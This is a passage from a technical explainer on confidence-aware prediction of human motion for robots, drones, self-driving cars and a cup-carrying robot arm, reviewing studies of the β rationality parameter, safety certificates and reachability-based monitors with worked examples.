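The limit is meant to apply to the whole flight, and this is harder to check. The chance of a collision at some point on a path depends on how the risks at different moments are related. Computing it exactly would mean considering every route the person might take, for which there is no time. Treating the moments as independent would be quick but too pessimistic, because a person who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later. So Fisac and colleagues take the highest probability at any single moment and use it for the whole path:

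P(collision on the path) ≈ the largest P(collision at time τ), over all times τ on the path

The true risk can be much higher than this figure but not lower, because a whole path is at least as risky as its worst moment. Suppose a path has ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each. The rule gives 0.9% and accepts the path. That figure is correct if the ten risks always occur together, but the total is 8.6% if they are independent and 9% if no two can occur together.

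Fisac and colleagues accept that the approximation is optimistic, but reply that the drone keeps replanning and can turn aside when the estimated risk rises. This is a fair answer when the drone has enough time to move. With the 0.7 m square above, a drone directly in the person's way has to move 0.35 m to the side, which takes 1.4 seconds at 0.25 m/s. She walks 1.4 m in that time, so if she turns towards the drone from closer than that, a new plan may come too late. Lu and colleagues attribute the slow flight in such demonstrations to slow prediction, and have since made the computation much faster.

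For replanning to work, the drone's belief must also change soon enough. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the longest time a robot could need to become 90% sure of a person's goal. In their driving simulation, a self-driving car turns left across the path of an oncoming car that may go straight or turn. The self-driving car first guards against both possibilities, then commits to the more likely one. When it started with the wrong belief and committed after a third of a second, the average closest distance between the cars was −1.55 m, meaning that they overlapped. When it waited for the calculated worst-case time, the average was 0.54 m. The calculation is for beliefs about goals, but a belief about β also takes time to change.

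A fixed threshold has another weakness when confidence is low. In the hall, all 16 places she could reach in three steps had a probability above 1% at β = 0.05. In ten steps she could reach 121 places, but only 29 of them have a probability of at least 1%, so the drone could plan a path through the other 92. Greater uncertainty about where she will be spreads the probability over more places, so almost any place far enough in the future falls below the threshold and is treated as safe.

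### What the certificate covers

Fisac and colleagues call the result a probabilistic safety certificate. The part about the drone's own motion is a worst-case guarantee. The drone will stay inside the tracking-error box as long as its motion matches its flight model and the wind stays within the assumed limits.

The part of the certificate about the person is a probability computed from the drone's model of her. If she walks faster than the model assumes, or steadily towards a goal that isn't in the model, she may be in the drone's path more than 1% of the time. Estimating β makes such errors smaller and shorter, but the estimate comes from the same model and can change only after she has done something unexpected. The certificate also depends on the drone having her correct position. In the experiments an infrared motion-capture system supplied her position about 235 times a second, and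 Fisac and colleagues note that a more realistic setting would need another method, such as laser ranging.

Even under the model's own assumptions, the collision probability that the drone compares with 1% is not a firm limit on the risk. The calculation assumes the worst tracking error, which makes the estimate too high, but counts only the riskiest moment, which makes it too low. The 2018 paper nevertheless describes its paths as collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". Fridovich-Keil and colleagues are more careful, saying that the paths are collision-free with a probability chosen by the user "to a good approximation".

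### Forty-eight recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three settings. They replayed each walk three times while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal, once with β estimated during the flight, once with β fixed at 0.05 and once with β fixed at 10. All three drones used the same planner and the same 1% rule. For each flight, the researchers measured the smallest horizontal distance between drone and person, as a stand-in for safety, and the drone's flight time.

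In the setting with a complete model, people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew. In another, they had the same start and goal but had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. In the last, they walked in a triangle, visiting two known goals and then returning to the start, which was not among the goals in the drone's model. The results appear as box plots, and they come out as follows:

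| Setting | Minimum distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three drones |
| Unseen coffee spill | Greatest with estimated β; both fixed values came closer to the person | Shortest with estimated β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three drones | Several seconds shorter with estimated β than with either fixed value |

When the model was complete, estimating β did no harm. The drone's confidence in the model was low at first but soon rose because the person walked a direct path. Fisac and colleagues had expected the drone with β at 0.05 to be slower in this case, but it was not.

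The coffee spill is the only setting in which estimating β kept the drone farther from people. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it also arrived sooner. The drone with β fixed at 10 came too close, as expected, because it kept predicting that the person would walk straight through the spill. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer, which is more surprising because the low value was supposed to make it cautious. This may be partly because always predicting random steps soon spreads the probability so thinly that few places on the map reach 1%. If so, a permanently low β is not a safe default, at least under a fixed threshold.

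With the unknown goal, estimating β only saved time. It lets the drone fly efficiently during the two legs that its model explains and become cautious on the third.

These results are encouraging for a simple method, but they can't confirm the 1% figure. If the true collision rate in some setting were 5%, 16 walks would still have a 44% chance of producing no collisions. The replayed walkers also couldn't step aside or be startled. Fisac and colleagues flew a real palm-sized quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also report a hardware demonstration. These demonstrations show that the system runs in real time, but they don't measure how often it fails.

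The baselines also limit the comparison. Fisac and colleagues chose fixed β values of 0.05 and 10 as opposite extremes, and they didn't test a moderate value such as 1. In the hall, a fixed β of 1 would have kept the drone away from 9 of the 16 places after three steps, whatever the person had been doing. The experiment shows that adjusting β beats always trusting the model and always distrusting it, but a well-chosen constant might have provided some of the same advantage.

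## Predicting several people at once

Fisac and colleagues left rooms with more than one person to future work. One obstacle is the amount of computation that prediction takes. To map where a person may be one time step from now, the robot has to consider every goal, every value of β and every action for each cell of the floor grid that she might occupy. With 50 by 50 cells, ten goals, five values of β and 96 actions, that makes up to 12 million combinations per time step, or 120 million for ten steps. Halving the width of the cells quadruples both numbers.

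Predicting several people jointly takes far more computation than predicting one person. One person has 2,500 possible positions on this grid, two people have 6.25 million pairs of positions, and five people have about 10¹⁷ combinations. The practical choice is to predict each person separately, although these predictions ignore how people affect one another.

### Robots in a fixed order of priority

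Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, give each person her own map and her own belief about goal and β. The planner combines the maps only when it checks a point on a possible path. If p₁ is the probability of hitting the first person at that moment, p₂ the second, and so on, then

P(hitting anyone) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

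This formula treats the people's positions as independent, which matters little when the probabilities are small. For two people at 0.9% each, it gives 1.79%, and the true figure can't exceed 1.8% however their movements are related. The bigger problem is that p₁ and p₂ may themselves be wrong, because neither map accounts for how two people step around each other when they are about to meet.

Bajcsy and colleagues rely on β to compensate for the gap. They hypothesize that once someone steps aside, β will fall and that person's map will spread out.

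The formula also means that each extra person uses up some of the permitted risk. With a limit of 1% and ten people nearby, a robot can accept only about 0.1% from each on average.

Robots are easier to plan around than people because they can send each other their plans. The designers rank the robots in advance. The first robot plans around the people and the fixed obstacles and ignores the other robots. The second also avoids the first robot's planned path, widened by that robot's tracking-error bound, and the third avoids the widened paths of both. This replaces one very large planning problem with a smaller one for each robot, but it needs a fast and reliable network. Low-ranked robots can also use only the space that higher-ranked robots leave free. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how to ensure that a robot with a safe plan now will still find one later.

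The demonstration used two small quadcopters and two volunteers, who had to walk around each other to reach their destinations. As they did, the system's predictions for the next two seconds became less certain. One quadcopter waited for a person to pass, and both continued once the predictions had become more certain again. This is the behaviour the hypothesis predicts, though a single demonstration can't show how often it happens in time.

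A larger simulation had five robots and ten pedestrians on a 25 by 20 m section of the Berkeley campus. All five robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. The simulated pedestrians steered away from each other and from the robots, but the predictor did not account for this behavior. It made the pedestrians harder to predict, but also easier to avoid than people who ignore robots.

Predicting one person's motion took 0.15 seconds on average, and planning one robot's path took 0.23 seconds. Ten predictions in a row would therefore take 1.5 seconds, most of the two seconds they cover. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that a computer can make the predictions in parallel, and that they hadn't yet tried to speed up the prediction step.

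### Particles in place of a grid

Lu and colleagues (2026) did speed it up. Their method replaces the sweep over the grid with particles, which are imagined copies of the person:

1. The robot updates its belief about her goal and β from her latest movement, as before.
2. It places 8,192 particles at her present position.
3. Each particle draws an action at random, using the Boltzmann formula and the current belief, and moves accordingly.
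4. The particles repeat this for every future time step.
5. The robot counts the particles in each grid cell. If 82 of them are in a cell, she has about a 1% chance of being there.

The grid is now used only to count particles. The particles don't affect one another, so a graphics processor, which does thousands of simple calculations at once, can move them all together. Sampling introduces some random error, which matters most for small probabilities. A region with a true probability of 0.1% should contain about eight particles, but could easily contain five or eleven.

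Lu and colleagues also simplify the calculation by holding the belief fixed while the particles move. Strictly, the belief should change as they move. If the person walked two steps to the left, the robot would see those steps and think the left-hand goal more likely. Bansal and colleagues' reachability predictor tracks these changes by treating the belief as part of the person's state. This adds one dimension to the calculation when there are two possible goals, but would add 49 with ten goals and five values of β.

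The error this shortcut introduces depends on how the particles use the frozen belief. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) divides its samples among the goals in proportion to the belief, and each sample keeps its goal throughout. This adds no error if the person doesn't change her mind during those few seconds. But if a particle redraws its goal at every step from a belief split evenly between left and right, it has only a 3% chance of taking six steps towards the same goal, as a real person would. Most particles end up somewhere between the two goals. In one of Lu and colleagues' recorded runs, the prediction for a person who had just set off was an average of two goals.

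The gain in speed is large. These are the times, in seconds, for predicting one person with 8,192 particles, ten goals, five values of β and 96 actions:

| | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 0.130 | 2.493 |
| Ordinary processor, compiled code | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Graphics processor, without compiling | 2.826 | 3.253 |
| Graphics processor, compiled code | 0.007 | 0.008 |

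The last row amounts to about 125 predictions a second. At ten steps, it is about 300 times faster than the first row, which uses plain Python code, and about 29 times faster than compiled code on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor without compiled code is the slowest option. Every row uses particles, and Lu and colleagues expect a full calculation without them to be much slower.

If a person walks at 1.42 m/s towards a robot coming at 1 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by about 6 m in the 2.5 seconds that the plain version takes, and by 2 cm in 0.008 seconds. Such rates are also possible without graphics hardware, at least for a single target. Yin and colleagues report about 270 updates a second for a method that also estimates the goal and a β-like parameter as it runs.

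### When the predictions fill the room

Lu and colleagues tested their method on a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while people walked to randomly chosen places. A fixed camera tracked the people 30 times a second. With a planner that searched for a complete route, the robot predicted the motion of five people 11 times a second and averaged 0.7 m/s. In separate tests, with a planner that looked four seconds ahead and revised its plan 30 times a second, it predicted the motion of two people 45 times a second and reached its top speed of 1.1 m/s. The drone in the 2018 study planned for speeds of no more than 0.25 m/s, though it was a different kind of machine.

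Even with faster computing, the robot became too cautious when several people were in the room, because their predicted positions covered most of the free floor. The predictions reached three seconds ahead, and in that time a person walking at a normal pace can get 4.3 m away in any direction. A circle of that radius has an area of 57 m², which is more than the room's 52 m². Low confidence in the model of even one person can therefore spread some probability over nearly everywhere the robot might go.

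Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the extreme case the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Confidence-aware prediction is prone to this problem because it responds to a poor model by enlarging the area the robot must avoid around each person. The robot can usually still find a way around one pedestrian, but the enlarged areas around several people can block every path.

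Lu and colleagues' remedy was to give fast movements practically no probability whenever the camera classed someone as stationary. This freed up floor space for the robot, but it also overrode the confidence estimate. The restriction applied at every β, so no value of β could widen the prediction before a stationary person suddenly set off. The robot had to wait until the camera registered that the person was moving. The researchers also reset the belief about goals and β to uniform whenever someone left a goal, so the robot had to rebuild its confidence for each new walk.

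The route-searching planner had another weakness. If it couldn't find a collision-free path in the time available, the robot kept following its previous path, which was chosen before the latest predictions.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) handles this situation more explicitly. Its robot compares its past forecasts with where people went, without using β, and widens its safety margin when the errors exceed the margin too often. The planner treats these margins as penalties, so it can always propose a path, and a separate check decides whether the path respects them. If it doesn't, the robot tries a set of slower or stopping manoeuvres. If none of those passes, it brakes and records that it had no certified option.

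The accompanying guarantee depends on that record. In the long run, the robot is too close to someone for at most a chosen target share of the time, plus the shares of time when it had no certified option or the tracker missed a person. If the target is 10% and the robot has no certified option 15% of the time, the bound is 25% even with perfect tracking. The method also needs a larger margin in crowds because it pools everyone's errors. If every forecast is off by 0.2 m, the pooled error is 0.2 m with one person and 0.45 m with five. Separate β values, by contrast, confine the extra caution to the person who is behaving unexpectedly.

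### Near misses and people who react

Lu and colleagues also saw near misses between the robot and people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They don't say how many, so the tests don't show how safe the robot was. Some predictions passed through obstacles. The researchers suggest adding FaSTrack, which bounds tracking error but wouldn't correct a wrong prediction of a person.

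So the same system was too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. A wider prediction would have helped with some near misses but made the crowding worse. Adjusting β alone can't resolve this, because it changes how far the probability spreads, but the model still lacks the reason for the person's movement.

People often changed course because of the robot, and a model that leaves out the robot's influence can't explain the change. It also misses that people make room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even perfect forecasts of each person's path wouldn't keep a robot from freezing. If a row of people fills a corridor, their forecast paths leave no gap, although one of them may step aside when the robot approaches.

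The best field evidence comes from *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, in which Trautman, Ma and colleagues completed 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The crowds reached nearly one person per square metre. Lu and colleagues' room, with five people in it, had about a tenth of that density, and the simulated campus had a fiftieth, so the confidence-aware systems haven't been tested in a comparable crowd.

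A robot can't count on people to cooperate, though. The cafeteria robot was nearly invisible to customers in denser crowds until the researchers gave it a bulkier body, a head and a sun hat. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people, two at a time, as they built block towers in a 3.5 m square shared with a robot. The people did significantly less to avoid collisions than the robot did. At the site with the smaller robot, they moved, on average, towards a collision with it.

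The same study gives a reason to doubt that better forecasts alone will improve navigation. Stratton and colleagues tested the robot with four different predictors and in a fifth version that didn't perceive people. Lower average prediction error went with slightly lower combined productivity for people and robot, and the version that didn't perceive people outperformed both versions with predictors meant to capture cooperation. Average error also doesn't show which mistakes matter. A robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of her and block her way. None of the five versions estimated its confidence, so the study doesn't test whether β would have detected such mistakes.

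## Cars whose drivers react to each other

Suppose a self-driving car is about to enter a roundabout, and an approaching driver slows down to let it in. If the robot predicts her motion from her destination alone, it can't explain why she slowed, so its estimate of β falls even though she behaved sensibly. A robot that models its own influence on her can still misjudge who influences whom. If it expects her to make room, but she holds her speed because she expects the robot to wait, she again looks irrational.

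In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate the driver's role together with β. These estimates determine how much of her possible behaviour the car guards against.

### Leaders and followers

The driver model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, chooses a plan knowing that the other, the follower, will respond to it. The human driver can have either role. As a follower, she takes the robot's path as given:

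P(her path | follower, β) ∝ exp(β × R(her path, robot's path))

As a leader, she counts on the robot to adapt:

P(her path | leader, β) ∝ exp(β × R(her path, robot's best response to her path))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". R is her reward, a weighted sum of five features: driving near the speed limit, moving smoothly, keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding collisions. Tian and colleagues learned the weights from recorded human driving.

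The robot considers three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20) and two roles, which gives six pairs of role and confidence. It applies the joint update to the last two seconds of both cars' motion, with the role in place of θ. The human driver could have taken infinitely many paths, so the robot compares her path with a finite sample of plausible acceleration and steering profiles.

Suppose the robot starts to merge, and she can slow down, hold her speed or swerve. If she is a follower, slowing down has a cost of 0 and the other options have a cost of 2. If she is a leader, holding her speed has a cost of 0 and the others have a cost of 2. Suppose she holds her speed. A robot that considers only the follower role raises the probability of β = 0.1 from a third to 74%. A robot that considers both roles becomes 84% sure that she is leading and lowers the probability of β = 0.1 to 27%. If she swerves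 instead, neither role explains it, so the second robot keeps each role at 50% and raises the probability of β = 0.1 to 74%.

### Shrinking the worst case

The estimate goes to a safety monitor, which lets the car's ordinary planner drive until a collision might become unavoidable and then takes over. Tian and colleagues find that point with backward reachability analysis, which works backwards in time from collisions to find every state from which the human driver could force a collision within two seconds, whatever the robot did. A state consists of the other car's relative position and heading and both cars' speeds.

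Suppose the robot has just merged ahead of her at her own speed. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and she can accelerate at 4 m/s². In two seconds she can gain ½ × (4 − 2) × 2² = 4 m on it, so (leaving steering aside) any gap of less than 4 m is unsafe. If the model caps her acceleration at 2 m/s², she can't gain on the robot in the model, and a gap of 3 m counts as safe.

The monitor rules out actions in four steps:

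1. It averages the predictions of the six pairs, weighted by the current belief.
2. It discards every sampled path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the extremes of acceleration and turning on the remaining paths.
4. It looks up the unsafe set for those limits in a collection computed in advance.

A high β therefore narrows the limits. As β falls, the limits widen to include the discarded paths again, and the unsafe set grows towards the worst case.

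The cutoff has to suit the number of sampled paths. With 100 paths and nearly uniform predictions at β = 0.1, each path has a probability of about 1% at that β. A path with almost no probability at higher values of β therefore stays above the cutoff as long as the probability that β = 0.1 is above about 10%. With 2,000 paths, a uniform prediction would give each path a probability of 0.05%, which is below the cutoff.

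### Simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on three kinds of simulated driver, running 20 interactions per kind in each of two scenarios. The rational driver followed the game, the noisy driver followed it imperfectly, and the distracted driver kept her controls constant. The override rate is how often the monitor took control, and the last column gives the increase in the robot's reward over the worst-case monitor.

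| Scenario and driver | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, confidence-aware monitor | Increase in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, rational | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

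Neither monitor allowed a collision. The confidence-aware monitor intervened far less than the worst-case monitor with drivers whose behavior its model could explain, and about as often with the distracted driver. The robot's planner wrongly modeled the human as a follower throughout, so the monitor also had to compensate for the planner's errors.

Two further tests on the roundabout removed one part of the method at a time. Without β, the robot inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game's predictions, and it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. Without the game, the robot kept β but assumed that the driver ignored it. It never collided, but its confidence stayed low even with the rational driver, and its override rate was 24.7, slightly above the worst-case monitor's 23.3. The full method earned about 29% more reward. In these simulations, β prevented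 the collisions and the game made the robot more efficient.

### Recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 interactions between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the unsafe sets with the smallest set their approach could justify, which they computed from the controls the other driver used over the next two seconds. The confidence-aware set was significantly closer to this minimum than the worst-case set was, and the recorded cars entered it significantly less often.

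They still entered it, and even the smallest set required more caution than real drivers show, partly because the reachability game assumes an opponent who is trying to collide. Tian and colleagues consider safety preserved because their set was, on average, larger than the minimum. But the set may still have been too small at some moments, and a replay can't show how either driver would have responded to an intervention.

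### Keeping every action that is likely enough

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar cutoff to pedestrians without estimating β. It develops the predictor that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019, which treats all sufficiently likely actions alike and tracks how the robot's belief would change as the pedestrian moves.

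If every action that passes the cutoff under her true goal also passes it under the robot's current belief, the prediction is guaranteed to contain every place she can reach through those actions. This holds even if the robot has their exact probabilities wrong.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) reports tests of a new predictor on simulated walkers whose movements ranged from perfectly direct to random. The predictions covered about 45% of the area a walker could physically reach, roughly twice as much as an ordinary Bayesian predictor's, and remained accurate at every level of randomness. In a test with a wheeled robot, a person walked to a point midway between the two goals in the model. The Bayesian predictor led to a collision. The robot was forced out of the test area when it guarded against everything she could do, but it passed safely when it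 used the new predictor.

### Updating the prediction in milliseconds

A monitor that depends on β also needs a new unsafe set whenever β changes. Tian and colleagues choose from a limited collection of these sets, but Nakamura and Bansal want β to take any value between its limits. They treat the bounds on the driver's steering and acceleration as extra dimensions of the state, for a total of 14 dimensions. Conventional grid methods can handle about six, so Nakamura and Bansal train a neural network in advance to approximate the solution. Checking for a collision then takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

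In the U-turn scene, the self-driving car approaches at 21 m/s. With the confidence estimate, it detects the possible collision 52 m before the stop line and brakes at 4.2 m/s². Without the estimate, it detects the collision with only 10 m left, but needs 22 m to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². In another scene, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars around her wait, so the network wrongly predicts that she will wait too. The self-driving car detects this possible collision at 48 m with the estimate and at 6 m without it. In both scenes, the car crashes without the estimate.

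Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest β by hand on these two scenes, so it may not suit others. Low confidence also restores only some of the excluded actions. For each control, the method keeps only the central 7.5% of the predicted bell curve. At the lowest β, 0.03, the curve is 5.8 times as wide, and the kept range covers about 41% of the original curve. Sharper steering or braking stays outside the prediction at every β. The method partly compensates by allowing for the driver to hold any control within the range for the full three seconds.

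### When the surprise comes first

All these methods rule out actions before it is known whether the person will take one. In the 3 m gap example, the driver has behaved like a follower, so the monitor has ruled out hard acceleration and allowed the gap. If she then accelerates at 4 m/s², β falls and the monitor restores the worst case, but the gap was already inside the worst-case unsafe set. Even if the robot accelerates as hard as it can from the same instant, she reaches it in 1.7 seconds unless she eases off. To prevent this, β would have had to fall before she accelerated, which is possible only if her earlier driving gave some warning.

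The simulations by Tian and colleagues don't test this case, because the distracted driver ignored the game from the start. Twenty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The monitor has some safety margin because it guards at every moment against the most extreme control on any remaining path, even if the path contains that control only briefly. A real driver is also unlikely to keep accelerating towards a collision. But the margin has no fixed size, and the worst-case guarantee no longer holds once the car has entered a state that the full calculation would have forbidden.

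Designers can calculate the minimum time that detection takes. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy and colleagues consider a robot that observes a pedestrian in a bookshop every 0.45 seconds and allows β to be 0 or 1. If the robot starts at 50% for each, the minimum time to become 90% sure that β is 0 ranges from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where she starts. Detection is quick near the door that the robot expects her to approach, because she can walk directly away from it. It is slower in a cramped corner, where every free move could lead to the door or somewhere else. The minimum times are longer if the robot starts with more trust in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend extra caution in constrained spaces.

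Regaining confidence can take even longer. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot starts 90% sure that a walker is moving at random. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she is walking straight. A robot that loses trust easily may therefore be needlessly cautious much of the time.

A more direct approach is to include the delay in the safety calculation. *Deception Game* (2023) analyses the physical state and the robot's belief together, so the robot can plan for how its belief will change during the interaction. In the merging example, this analysis could reject the 3 m gap because any change in belief would come too late. The predictor from *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* also tracks future beliefs, but it still excludes any action below its cutoff.

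Newer work treats the delay as a statistical problem. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the errors of a neural network that predicts traffic. Even in ordinary traffic, these errors switch between a low and a high mode, so an alarm after every large error would go off constantly. Their monitor compares the pattern of recent errors with the pattern in the training data and keeps a running score:

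new score = max(0, old score + mismatch − allowance)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. As the threshold rises, the bound on the average delay grows roughly in proportion, while the guaranteed average time before a false alarm grows exponentially. On three driving datasets, the monitor cut the delay by 15–35% compared with similar methods at comparable false-alarm rates. But with a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the altered scenes, it also flagged 24% of normal scenes on highways and 39% in dense city traffic.

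This helps most with lasting changes, such as snow on the road. It can't solve the problem of the 3 m gap, because the full error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a reason to look closely at such detection scores. It examines monitors that try to recognise errors in a self-driving car's own planned path. Heading errors were common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, predicted them with a score of 0.795, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within sharp curves, every monitor was close to chance. An estimate of β could score well in the same way, by falling in every difficult situation without identifying the drivers the model gets wrong.

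## Showing a robot arm how to carry a cup

The drones and cars had to predict people's movements and keep out of their way. In reward learning, by contrast, a robot adopts the weights it infers as its own goal, so it may act on a mistake long after the person has gone. Bobu and colleagues tested whether β could be used to detect such mistakes, using a real version of the arm that carries a cup to a kitchen table. The arm supports its own weight while a person holds it and guides the cup from an upper shelf, past a laptop, to just above the table.

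The robot measures the same three features as before: efficiency (low speeds), distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It has to work out from the demonstration which of these, if any, the person cared about.

### From a demonstration to a belief

The robot uses the joint update over θ and β, which needs a finite list of values for each. Each weight in θ can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. Dropping the one with three zeros and scaling the rest to length one leaves 19 different vectors, because some combinations, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0), point the same way. The nine values of β run from 0.01 to 100, each about three times the previous one. The resulting 171 pairs all start with the same probability.

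None of the weights is negative, so none of the robot's hypotheses describes someone who wants the cup held high above the table. Her demonstration could look irrational to the robot even though the robot measures height. Someone whose weights fall between two of the 19 vectors will also look a little less consistent than she is.

In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested a similar grid in simulation, but interpreted β as the person's skill. When the simulated person's true weights and skill were missing from the grid, the average error in the skill estimate tripled, and the loss from using the wrong weights was about six times as large. A search over continuous values did better, but it can only find better weights for features the robot already has.

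### Fifteen hundred paths in place of all of them

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over every path the person could have shown, and there are infinitely many. Bobu and colleagues use 1,500 paths instead. To make each one, they draw a random θ of length one and run a standard path optimiser to find a good path for those weights.

This recipe yields varied paths that the arm can physically follow. But every sampled path is close to the best one for some mix of the robot's own features, so the sample contains few paths that are clumsy or serve some other purpose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is a heuristic with no theoretical justification, but say it works well in practice. They suggest replacing it with importance sampling, which weights each path to correct for how likely it was to be sampled.

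The sample matters because the robot judges the demonstration against it. For a given θ, raising β makes the demonstration more probable as long as the demonstration has a lower cost than the model's average path at that β. The best-fitting β therefore makes the two costs equal. If the demonstration has a higher cost than the unweighted average of the 1,500 paths, the lowest β on the list fits best.

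Suppose that under "avoid the laptop", 100 of the sampled paths have a cost of 0 and the other 1,400 have a cost of 2, for an average of 1.87. A demonstration with a cost of 1 is better than average, and the most probable β on the list is 1. If the recipe had instead produced 750 paths of each kind, the average would be 1. The same demonstration would then be average, and the most probable β would be 0.01, even though the person had done nothing differently.

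*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) examined this dependence on the alternatives. If one path leads left and an equally good one leads right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the left path's probability to 25%. In an online experiment with such a choice, 41% of people went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23%. A set of optimised paths can easily contain such near-copies, because different weights often lead to almost the same path.

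The researchers also had 12 people demonstrate three cup-carrying tasks on the same type of arm, and repeated the inference with different sets of 10 to 1,000 sampled paths. On the laptop task, with all 12 demonstrations pooled, the differences between the results shrank towards zero as the sets grew. This suggests that 1,500 paths are enough for a stable answer, though that answer could still be wrong, since sets sampled the same way can share the same bias.

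### Twelve people and four scenarios

Bobu and colleagues first tried the method on three single demonstrations. A computer-generated path that kept the cup as close to the table as possible gave the right weights with the highest β. A real person's clumsier attempt at the same task still gave the right weights, but with a lower β and a more spread-out belief. The third path, also computer-generated, kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot can't represent. The resulting belief was spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β, so this demonstration didn't identify one set of weights.

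For the main study, they recruited 12 people, let them practise with the arm, and recorded their demonstrations in four scenarios. The robot always had the same three features. The researchers ran the inference afterwards, once on single demonstrations and once on all 12 together:

| Participants' task | Feature known to the robot? | Single demonstrations | All 12 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights with high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, β about 1 |
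| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No weights favoured, low β | No weights favoured, even more belief in the lowest β |
| The same, from a different position | No | Some gave "avoid the laptop" with high β, others no clear weights and low β | Low β, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several sets of weights favoured, no clear peak | Right weights, fairly high β |

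### Keeping the cup away from the laptop

This task is easy to do perfectly because every path that stays outside the penalty radius has a laptop cost of zero. In the demonstration that Bobu and colleagues highlight, the belief peaked at β = 100, the highest value on the list.

Pooling moved the peak down to about 1 because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. The update assumes a single β for everyone, and a high β makes even one bad path extremely unlikely. In the set with 100 sampled paths of cost 0 and 1,400 of cost 2, ten demonstrations with cost 0 favour β = 100 over β = 1 by a factor of about 41,000, but a single demonstration with cost 2 favours β = 1 by a factor of more than 10⁸⁵.

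The robot still became more certain of the weights after pooling, because most of the demonstrations supported the same weights. So a fall in β doesn't always mean that the robot has learned the wrong thing, which makes a warning threshold hard to set. With a threshold of 3, the robot would accept the highlighted demonstration but raise an alarm over the pooled set, although the robot's features were adequate for both. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, but some of these would have to be poor demonstrations if the robot is going to learn from groups.

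The obvious fix is to give each person her own β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) does this and also lets each person's weights differ from the shared ones by a personal bias. Each person then influences the shared weights in proportion to her β, so two careless people can't lower the robot's confidence in the other ten. But this treats β as a trait of the person. If the two had steered close to the laptop to avoid something the robot couldn't represent, the method would discount the demonstrations that could have revealed the missing feature.

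### Keeping the cup away from the person

In the second scenario, the method worked as intended. The demonstrations scored poorly under all 19 weight vectors, so none gained much probability and β stayed low. Pooling the demonstrations strengthened the warning, whereas a robot with a fixed β could have become more confident in its least bad hypothesis.

A robot that plans with its average belief about θ in effect ignores such demonstrations. This prevents unintended learning, but the cup still passes close to the person. Bobu and colleagues also propose multiplying each hypothesis's cost by its β before averaging, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most sure about. They didn't test either planning method on the demonstrations, because this part of the study stopped once the beliefs were inferred.

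### The same request from another position

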